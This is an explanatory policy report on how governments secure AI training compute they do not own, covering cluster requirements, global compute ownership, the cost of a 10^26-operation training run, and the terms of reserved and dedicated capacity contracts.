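# How governments secure access to AI training compute they do not own

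## Training compute and the ways a government can get it

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from accelerators, which are chips designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. People measure it in operations or in hours of chip time. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to mean the services, hardware and infrastructure that computation needs. The broader sense is more useful for a government because chips alone cannot train a model.

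Training the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of accelerators working together, and private companies in a few countries own most clusters of that size. A government that wants to train a model, or to have a national laboratory or domestic company train one, can buy its own machines or get access to someone else's. It can get that access in ways that range from an ordinary rental contract to a legal order that the supplier must obey.

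### What a training cluster consists of

A training cluster is a set of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to work on one model together. At each step of training, the software splits the work across the accelerators, which compute their parts and exchange results before the next step begins. There are a very large number of steps, and slow links leave expensive accelerators idle during each exchange. A right to 20,000 accelerators spread over ten sites is therefore much less useful for most training than a right to one cluster of 20,000.

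Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, take the cabinet of accelerators as their basic unit and consider the electricity, water and building it needs. The newest cabinets draw so much power and give off so much heat that they need liquid cooling, and older data centres may need major upgrades to house them. A ministry's existing server hall may therefore be of little use. Data centres also need skilled staff to schedule jobs, replace failed parts and keep intruders out. Clancy and Naugle count these staff among the limits on compute because a country can train them only slowly and at high cost.

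National AI projects are usually far smaller than the largest computing sites. In 2025 the developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, planned to install 550,000 Nvidia accelerators at Colossus 2, its site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, calculated that they would need about 1,560 megawatts of power. The South Korean operator SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model on 1,024 accelerators, later 1,536, over about 73 days, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

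A job like SK Telecom's needs the same machines on the same network for weeks. Experiments, the trial runs in which researchers test data and model designs, are mostly smaller and can wait in a queue, but together they use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A government that contracts for only one big run has probably left out most of the work that leads up to it.

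Inference, the running of a finished model, consists of separate requests, so an operator can spread it over many sites. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, whereas training is a large, concentrated expense that does not depend on how many people will use the model. A small country therefore pays as much as a large one to train the same model. Inference is still a major use of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025.

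### The companies between a government and a working machine

A chip designer, usually Nvidia, decides which accelerators to develop, who gets the new ones first and what software supports them. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The data centre's owner controls the building, the grid connection and the cooling, and so decides what equipment is installed and when. The cloud operator runs the machines, admits users, schedules their jobs and holds the administrator accounts, so it can also shut a customer out. The AI developer contributes the code, the know-how and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but often owns little hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft,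 Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Google fills all four roles: it designs its own chips, owns and runs data centres, and trains models in them. At Abilene, Texas, the roles were split among several companies. Under the plan that Epoch AI recorded in 2025, Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. A government that signs with the last company in such a chain can get only what the earlier contracts allow, and it may never see those contracts.

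### Where the world's compute is and who owns it

Abecassis and colleagues, who propose that mid-sized states build frontier models together, put the United States at about 75 percent of global AI compute, China at 15 percent and the European Union at 5 percent. Those shares are based on Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters as of May 2025, which covers 10 to 20 percent of the world total according to the paper behind it, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The chart in their proposal shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined, while Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million worldwide. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, based on the chip's rated speed.) The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used the same data, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds.

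In a newer estimate based on customs records, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*, October 2026). That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The American share is still growing and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same analysis (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker. Its share of compute was 15 percent in the earlier estimate, but the method also changed, so the drop to 10 percent is not good evidence of a decline.

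Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave different figures at a conference in September 2026, saying that China has 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States has 46 percent (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). These figures are for computing capacity in general, so they may not be comparable with counts of AI chips.

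The best recent measure of Europe's compute is electrical power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the continent's known AI data centres will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about as much as the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI alone was using a year earlier.

Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding capacity they rent abroad and smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, about 4 percent of the world total. Including them brings China's share close to the 10 percent in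 the customs data, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, so its figures better indicate who controls the chips than who holds title to them.

Public machines are far below this scale. JUPITER, a European public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 GPUs. Through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the US government gives researchers access to federal machines and to capacity that companies donate. Nagar and Eaves calculated that the pilot offered the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. Few governments could afford to buy enough to close the gap. The Carnegie Endowment expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026 alone, or about 2 percent of US GDP. The amount of compute needed to catch up also keeps rising. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter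 has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

The best-known AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so governments may be able to rent some of the rest. On Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total. It is much harder to say how much of the remainder is in clusters big enough for frontier training and free of other commitments.

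### What governments have started

CNAS counts 185 sovereign AI projects as of June 2026. Its index includes only projects with government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

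The number of projects is a poor measure of capacity, because each project counts once whatever its size. A grant of about $4.2 million for shared computing at the University of Cape Town counts the same as a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi. The spending totals are also imprecise, because CNAS adds up announced intentions, signed contracts and money already spent, which its source documents do not consistently separate. By these rough totals, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent.

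More than three-fifths of the projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after the index first came out in April 2026, though some of these projects may have undisclosed partners. The term "sovereign compute" is therefore ambiguous. Strictly, it means capacity that a state can count on and direct under its own law, but a project can meet the CNAS criteria without providing that.

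### Why compute is a lever of policy

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, such as data and algorithms, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms supply it.

Compute is detectable, meaning that outsiders can find it. Large clusters need big buildings and a great deal of electricity, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI can track them through customs records. Detection has limits, though, and Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, which nobody can do with an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable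 because officials can count chips and hours, although a chip's rated speed is an imperfect guide to its performance in practice. Finally, the market shares of Nvidia and TSMC clearly show that compute has few suppliers.

Sastry and colleagues were mainly concerned with how governments can oversee and steer AI development. The same properties of compute both help and hurt a government that is seeking capacity for itself. It can contract for a stated number of accelerators and check that they arrive. But it has few sellers to choose from, all with other large customers. Compute is also excludable, so the operator can keep a government off the machines as easily as anyone else.

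### From purchase to compulsion

Owning the machines, operating them, having priority on them and having jurisdiction over them are different things, though discussions of national compute often conflate them. The owner holds title and can sell the machines. The operator decides from day to day what runs on them. A user with priority goes first when the machines are full but may have no other rights. A state with jurisdiction can make the owner or the operator obey its courts.

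CNAS lists a department of the Abu Dhabi government as the owner of the Abu Dhabi cloud and Oracle as its operator. The machines are in Abu Dhabi and subject to local law, but Oracle is an American company and is also subject to American law. It is unclear who gets priority when the machines are full, because CNAS's sources do not specify how access works in detail. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes the general legal point that having a company's headquarters or production in a country does not by itself give that country's government control.

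Analysts disagree about how much ownership is worth. Abecassis and colleagues accept that a partnership of states could begin by renting compute, but they think renting creates serious vulnerabilities over time, and they want to minimise the use of machines that are outside the member states or belong to foreign companies. CNAS argues, in effect, that a national data centre full of American chips only shifts a government's dependence from the cloud operator to the chip designer. They can both be right, because a cloud operator can close an account at once, whereas a chip designer can use its leverage mostly at the next purchase.

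The table sets out the main arrangements in their usual form. Dedicated capacity is a set of specific machines that serve one customer for the length of a contract. Reserved access is a right to a stated amount of capacity on whichever machines the provider chooses. Under take-or-pay terms, the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity.

| Arrangement | Who owns | Who operates | Who decides on use | Who bears the cost of idle time |
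|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Government | Government or contractor | Government | Government |
| Dedicated capacity | Provider | Provider | Government, within the contract | Government |
| Reserved access | Provider | Provider | Government chooses the jobs, provider the machines | Government under take-or-pay, otherwise provider |
| Lease of public land | Developer (the state keeps the land) | Developer or its tenant | Developer, except for any share promised to the state | Developer |
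| Co-funded or pooled machine | Funders or host | Host | Allocation body, by agreed shares | Funders |
| Subsidised private supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Users who meet the government's conditions | Mostly supplier |
| Standby reserve | Provider or government | Usually provider | Provider until the call-up, then government | Government, usually through a fee |
| Legal priority | Provider | Provider | Government, as far as its order reaches | Provider |

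The table has a separate column for idle time because accelerators lose value even when idle, and a training programme rarely keeps its machines equally busy all year. With a purchase, dedicated capacity or a land lease, whoever controls use also pays for idle time. In the other arrangements, one party can control use while another pays for idle time, as happens under legal priority. In the United States, a rated order requires a supplier to serve the government before its other customers, so the government gets priority without having paid to keep machines waiting, and the customers behind it bear the delay.

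## How much compute a national training run needs and what it costs

Whichever arrangement a government chooses, it has to know how many accelerators to ask for and for how long. One formula gives a first estimate:

time = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The operations are all the arithmetic in the run. Peak speed is, according to the chip's maker, the most operations per second that the chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak used to train the model. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

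### Sizing a run of 10^26 operations

A run of 10^26 operations makes a good example because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number to define a frontier model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, the run takes 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours. (A chip-hour is one accelerator working for one hour.)

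A cluster of 2,304 chips would need about 500 days for this run, and 110,000 chips would need about 10.5 days. Companies rented out capacity of both sizes in 2026. The 10.5-day estimate is optimistic because it assumes that all 110,000 chips share one fast network and that utilisation stays the same as the cluster grows. Training for 500 days is hardly practical. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so the model would be several generations behind by the time it was finished. To finish in 90 days, a government would need about 12,900 chips.

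Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and network links, could not reach a useful speed of 10^15 operations per second even at full utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 for the chip and assume only 15 to 35 percent utilisation for the main stage of training. At those rates, the example run takes 80 to 190 million chip-hours.

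Nvidia rates its newer B300 at roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, not counting a speed-up for sparse data that training seldom uses. Reaching a useful speed of 10^15 therefore requires about 44 percent utilisation. Denain and Wu chose a low range partly because of the H800's slow links, so a B300 may achieve 44 percent, but a cautious planner would not count on it. At 35 percent, the run takes 35 million chip-hours, or about 640 days on 2,304 chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the chip's peak speed and makes a useful 10^15 much easier to reach, at some risk to accuracy.

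### What a chip-hour costs

List prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay, so this estimate uses a signed contract. Axe Compute, which rents out accelerators, has a 2026 contract for 2,304 B300 chips over 36 months at $260 million. That is about 60 million chip-hours at roughly $4.30 each, enough for two of the example runs if the chips run constantly.

Google's contract with SpaceX is far larger. Google is to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to SpaceX's filing of June 5, 2026, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The total is about $30.4 billion, or roughly $11.50 per chip-hour, assuming about 730 hours in a month.

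SpaceX had already made a deal with Anthropic in May. Fortune (2026) reported roughly 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, while *Google Owns the World's Third-Largest Cloud* (Okafor) gives a little over 220,000 GPUs of mixed generations. The price per GPU-hour depends heavily on which count is right.

| Contract | Chips | Fee | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe Compute, 2026 | 2,304 | $260 million over 36 months | about $4.30 |
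| SpaceX and Anthropic, on Fortune's count | 325,000 | $1.25 billion a month | about $5.30 |
| SpaceX and Anthropic, on Okafor's count | 220,000 | $1.25 billion a month | about $7.80 |
| SpaceX and Google | 110,000 | $920 million a month | about $11.50 |

The two companies have since changed the terms of the Anthropic deal. Anthropic's filing lists a fee of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Both chip counts in the table are from the earlier terms, so dividing the new fee by either would give the wrong price per chip.

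It is unclear why Google pays almost three times as much per hour as Axe Compute's customer. According to The Next Web, Google's fee also covers CPUs, memory and related components, but this probably explains little of the difference because most accelerator rentals include them. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from the end of 2026, and suppliers usually charge more for that flexibility. But Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX also had a 90-day exit and cost much less per chip.

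Two other explanations seem more likely. If Google's chips are newer than most of Anthropic's, each one does more work in an hour, and the price per operation differs less than the price per hour. Google may also have paid more because it needed the chips quickly. It called the deal bridge capacity for surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, and few sellers can supply 110,000 accelerators within months. The published terms are not detailed enough to separate these effects.

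At these prices, 28 million chip-hours cost about $120 million on Axe Compute's terms and $320 million on Google's. Older chips cost less per hour, but a training run on them can cost more. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for the H800. At the midpoint of $2.25 and 25 percent utilisation, the example run costs about $250 million on H800s. It costs about $210 million at the same utilisation on B300s from Axe Compute, even though each chip-hour costs nearly twice as much.

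But a government cannot expect to pay only for the hours of the run. The run would take 10.5 days on 110,000 of SpaceX's chips, but SpaceX is not selling access for so short a period. Its customer Google will have paid about $5.5 billion by the end of March 2027, the earliest it can leave simply by giving notice. Axe Compute's customer pays much less in total but would wait well over a year for the finished model.

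### How large frontier runs are

These sums would mean little if the leading developers used ten times as many operations, but Anthropic, at least, mostly does not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that many took considerably fewer.

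Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, or training methods that get more capability from each operation. He thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 50 days on 2,304 chips at the useful speed in the example.

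The statement covers most of the models, but the exceptions may be the most capable ones. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the count includes the later stages of training. In a reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's largest models, used more than 10^26 operations, and takes 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5. These figures are guesses. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations would need about 83 million chip-hours and cost about $360 million at Axe Compute's price.

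A government also cannot assume it would match Anthropic's efficiency. Anthropic found many of its methods through its own research and has not published them all. A national team using published methods may need several times as many operations to train an equally good model, or may get a weaker model from the same amount of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

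### Why one final run understates the need

The final run produces the model a developer releases. Before it, researchers run experiments, train models they never release, and use existing models to write synthetic training data. Jobs crash, and engineers restart them from saved copies. Some ideas that work in small tests fail in larger ones.

Denain and Wu estimated how much research and development (R&D) compute spending goes to final training runs. They took the spending that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public and compared it with the estimated cost of training each company's released models, allowing a one-quarter lag between spending and release. They then compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

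| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

At these ratios, a programme with a $120 million final run costs about $500 million to $1.2 billion in total. It needs 120 to 290 million chip-hours, which is two to five times the total in Axe Compute's three-year contract.

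The range is only a rough guide. The shares measure spending, and experiments usually run at lower utilisation than final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. MiniMax's share also depends on an uncertain estimate for Hailuo, its family of video models. Excluding Hailuo lowers the share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo's research. All three companies released several models in the period, whereas a government may want only one.

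Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's figures fit this idea, but Z.ai's do not. A government catching up may save on research, but three companies are too few to base a budget on. Some of the saving can come from copying another developer's model. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and a developer can use such exchanges to train a model to imitate Claude. A state that did this to a partner's model would risk losing access to it.

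More recent accounts from Anthropic show a similar pattern. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. Even at Google's price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost only about 7 percent of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Anthropic trained several models in those months and pays its own prices rather than Google's, but it explains how the company can need an enormous number of chips even though its final training runs are modest.

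Post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, adds to the cost. Its main stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training software rewards good answers. According to Kaplan, this is where a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning. A government that pays only for the text-prediction stage would therefore get a much less useful model.

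Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If this stage takes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the example run, at 10 percent utilisation on B300 chips, it needs about 12 million chip-hours, on top of the 28 million for the rest of the run.

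A national laboratory with good researchers but little compute for experiments will progress slowly, because researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a laboratory with the same researchers and a tenth of the compute progresses at about 35 percent of its former rate. The exponents are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for a state laboratory, but losing compute would slow progress with other values too.

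### Whether a state needs to train at the frontier

Many governments could afford a programme of $500 million to $1.2 billion, but whether they should want one is disputed. Abecassis and colleagues argue for joint frontier models because of the danger of dependency. A government that uses a foreign developer's model as an online service does not control the price, and it can lose access if either the developer or its home government cuts it off. Losing access would do more harm the more the government's administration relies on the model.

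Buyers also do not get the best models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. The difference hardly matters for a tax office, but it might matter a great deal in cyber defence or intelligence. A state with only purchased models would have to accept whatever its supplier chose to release.

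A government can instead rely on partners' models and spend the money on software and services that use them. It can sign with several developers, so that no single one can leave it without a model, and it pays nothing for failed experiments. Training at home would not end its dependency. CNAS's point about data centres full of American chips also applies to a national model trained on them, since the government would need more of those chips for the next version.

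Much of this disagreement is about how likely a cut-off is and what form it would take. Having several suppliers protects a state well against a quarrel with one company, but much less well if all of them are American and the US government restricts exports. A state can reduce this risk without training anything by obtaining a copy of a model's weights and running the model on machines it controls. The supplier could then refuse updates but could not easily take back the copy.

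Many public services also need very little compute. A ministry might adapt an openly published model with 70 billion parameters (the numerical weights set by training) to its own case files, using a billion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the job needs 4.2 × 10^20 operations, about 240,000 times fewer than the example run. At 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, a server with eight chips would finish in about 15 hours. This would cost about $500 at Axe Compute's price. Even with poor utilisation and twenty repeats, the cost would be trivial for a government.

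In 16-bit form, the finished model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single B300. A service with millions of users would need many more chips, but these could be spread across several ordinary data centres. Quality is the main limit, because a model of this size may sort letters and summarise files well enough but still fail at long, complicated tasks that a frontier model can handle.

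A state can train its own model and accept that it will be behind, a middle option between adapting someone else's model and competing with Anthropic. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax each developed a range of models with about $140 million to $220 million of R&D compute in a year. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek, also Chinese, came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, but that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users.

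This middle course makes most sense for a state that can tolerate a lag and wants a model in its own language or one whose training data it can inspect. It also keeps a team in practice. For general office work, the case for national training is weak, and the money would probably do more good if spent on applications and secure inference capacity.

A state that wants to stay at the frontier takes on a recurring cost. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Better algorithms may keep final training runs below 10^26 operations, but the research that finds those algorithms is getting more expensive,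 and a government cannot save unused chip-hours for next year's experiments.

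## Contracts for dedicated and reserved capacity

Every rental contract has to settle who pays for unused chip-hours, who bears changes in the market price, and who bears the loss if the machines arrive late. The terms range from hourly rental to years of unconditional payments. A firmer contract usually makes access more certain but leaves the customer paying for idle time.

### Types of contract

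Under an on-demand contract, the customer asks for machines when it needs them, pays by the hour and stops when it likes. The provider bears the cost of idle machines, but the customer risks a rise in the list price or a shortage of machines, with no promised delivery date.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells reserved compute in blocks. Under the terms in AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can book a block up to eight weeks ahead but cannot cancel, move or split it. The customer therefore pays for any time in the block that it doesn't use. The price varies with supply and demand until the customer buys and then stays fixed, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*.

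US agencies have been able to buy these blocks since June in GovCloud, AWS's regions for government and regulated industries, according to AWS (2026). A block reserves up to 64 machines, each with eight accelerators, for up to six months. The largest block therefore has 512 accelerators and supplies about 2.2 million chip-hours, or 8 percent of the 28 million in the example run of 10^26 operations. A customer can hold 256 machines across several blocks on the same date, but AWS promises to place machines close together only within a block. These blocks suit experiments and the adaptation of existing models, but a government that wants a frontier-scale run has to negotiate a larger contract.

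The usual contract is for a dedicated cluster. Axe Compute (2026) signed a five-year contract in July for more than 9,200 B300 chips in a cluster that it will design, own and operate for one customer. The price is over $1.5 billion, or about $3.70 per chip-hour, compared with $4.30 in the company's three-year contract. The longer commitment probably explains part of the discount, though the cluster is also four times as large as the one in the three-year contract. A fixed price protects the customer if rental prices rise but leaves it overpaying if they fall, which may well happen because faster chips come out every year.

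Contracts for dedicated clusters often include take-or-pay terms. A customer with a three-year Axe Compute contract owes deposits, prepayments and monthly advance fees even if it uses less than it ordered, according to Particle.news' *Axe Compute Secures $260 Million NVIDIA GPU Deal as Shares Jump 146%*. These terms give the supplier predictable income because the customer pays for all idle time.

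A third party can also take on the risk that capacity goes unused. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy whatever capacity the cloud company CoreWeave fails to sell through April 2032, in a deal that Converge Digest valued at $6.3 billion. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the startup Archera insures customers instead. It keeps part of the discount a customer gets for committing and pays the difference on anything left unused.

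An option gives the customer, for a fee, the right to obtain capacity later at an agreed price. A cancellable reservation is similar. AWS lets customers book some capacity up to 120 days ahead and, under a change announced in *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026), cancel the booking, sometimes for a charge. The charge works like an option fee, except that the customer pays it only when cancelling.

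| Contract | Price risk | Idle time | Late delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Customer | Provider | Customer, since the provider promises no date |
| Reserved access | Customer until purchase, then fixed | Customer, for the reserved period | Provider owes whatever remedy the terms give |
| Dedicated cluster | Fixed, so the customer loses if rents fall | Customer | Depends on when payment starts and on damages |
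| Take-or-pay | Fixed, as above | Customer, even with no use at all | Customer too, if fees start before the machines work |
| Option | Provider, if the price of use is fixed | Provider, in return for the fee | Customer, unless the provider keeps machines ready |

### When reserving is worth it

A reservation costs the same whether or not the government has work for the machines. On-demand capacity costs nothing when idle but may be unavailable when needed. A government should reserve when

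r < u[(1 − q)s + qL]

Here r is the reserved price per chip-hour, u is the share of hours in which the government needs the machines, s is the on-demand price, q is the chance that no capacity is available when needed, and L is the loss for each chip-hour missed. The right-hand side is the expected cost of relying on the on-demand market, since in each hour of need the government either finds a machine and pays s or finds none and loses L.

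The figures below are illustrative, with r = $4.30, s = $8 and L = $40.

| Share of hours needed (u) | Chance of finding none (q) | Expected on-demand cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | $4.32 | About equal |
| 0.3 | 0 | $2.40 | On demand |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | $6.24 | Reserve |
| 0.6 | 0 | $4.80 | Reserve |

If capacity is always available on demand, reserving it costs less only when the government uses more than 54 percent of the reserved hours. A final training run keeps its machines busy nearly all the time, so the government should reserve capacity for it even when supply is plentiful. The choice is harder for earlier experiments. An agency can make a reservation worthwhile by lending its idle hours to other agencies, and AWS lets customers share most reserved blocks among several accounts.

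The loss L is the hardest number to estimate. If 100 researchers who together cost $50 million a year use 2,304 chips, their idle time adds only about $2.50 per chip-hour. A loss of $40 therefore makes sense only if the delay itself causes large losses, as it might for a defence programme with a deadline. The value of q also depends on the size of the job, because a provider with 20 free machines may not have 2,000 on one network. In a crisis, need and scarcity rise together, so the average chance of finding no capacity in a normal year underestimates q.

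Providers can also fail to deliver reserved hours. If a provider leaves 10% of them undelivered, charges nothing for those hours, and the government finds no replacement, the expected cost of reserving in the first case rises to 0.9 × $4.30 + 0.1 × 0.3 × $40, or about $5.07. Reserving is then clearly worse than buying on demand, so the terms on late delivery can matter as much as the price.

An option contract may cost less than both. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agency pays a holding fee of $1.50 for every hour, plus $6 for each hour it uses the machines. If it uses them 30 percent of the time, it pays an average of $3.30 per hour, counting idle hours. A provider can afford such terms only if it can rent the machines to other customers in the meantime and move those customers off quickly when the agency needs them.

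### What a contract has to settle

The contract should specify the quantity as a number of accelerators of a named type on one network, with stated link speeds and storage, rather than as a sum of money or a number of machines. The customer should also test the cluster with a real training job before accepting it. A poor network could cut utilisation from 44 to 35 percent even if the supplier delivered every chip it promised. On the B300 figures in the previous section, that would add 7 million chip-hours to a run of 10^26 operations, or about $30 million at Axe Compute's three-year price.

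Delivery terms need a delivery date, the event that starts the fees, and a later date after which the customer can leave without paying. Axe Compute planned to start installing its three-year cluster in the third quarter of 2026. A start date protects the customer much less than a completion date, because half a cluster may be useless for the customer's planned job. A government that accepts delivery in stages should pay the full rate only when the whole network works.

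Chips fail often in large training runs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. AWS keeps spare capacity in each of its blocks, so a customer can stop a failed machine and start a replacement after about ten minutes at no extra charge, according to traeai's *使用 EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML 和 SageMaker Training Plans*. The terms are less generous for UltraServers, AWS's larger systems of tightly linked machines. If one develops a fault, the customer can keep using it as it is or stop everything on the block and wait for AWS to report that the repair is finished. A negotiated contract can set the number of spares on site and a maximum repair time.

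During a three-to-five-year contract, the supplier may want to substitute other hardware. A promise of "equivalent" chips is risky, because two chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory and network links, and the slowest chips in a cluster slow down the rest. A move from Nvidia chips to Amazon's Trainium chips would also require rewriting software. The safest test is whether the customer's own training job runs at least as fast on the new machines.

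Law Insider's *Common use of Service Features Clause in Contracts* includes a clause from CoreWeave's agreements that takes a softer approach to changes in service features. If a change needs the customer's consent and the customer refuses, the parties meet within ten days to find an alternative, and CoreWeave must still meet the specifications in the order. The customer may also want the right to move to newer chips, which AWS's blocks don't offer because each is for one type of machine.

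If a power cut, a late shipment or another customer's larger order causes a shortage, the contract can give the government priority, divide the remaining capacity proportionally among customers, or let the supplier decide. Priority is valuable only if the supplier has not also sold it to someone else, so the government should ask for written assurance of this. It should also secure the right to extend the reservation. AWS, for example, starts shutting machines down 30 minutes before a reserved block ends, even if a training job is nearly finished.

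A step-in right allows the customer, or a contractor it chooses, to run the facility if the supplier cannot. Governments often include one in long contracts for hospitals and prisons. For a training cluster, they would need advance consent from the building's owner and from any lenders with a claim on the chips. They would also need administrator passwords, software licences and people who know the system. The right is easier to use when the customer already does much of the work. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is for bare-metal machines, which come without the provider's software layer, so the customer controls most of what runs on them. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon says AWS will install up to 150,000 chips in a data centre built by the company HUMAIN. This gives HUMAIN physical control of the site, but it probably could not run AWS's systems without AWS's help.

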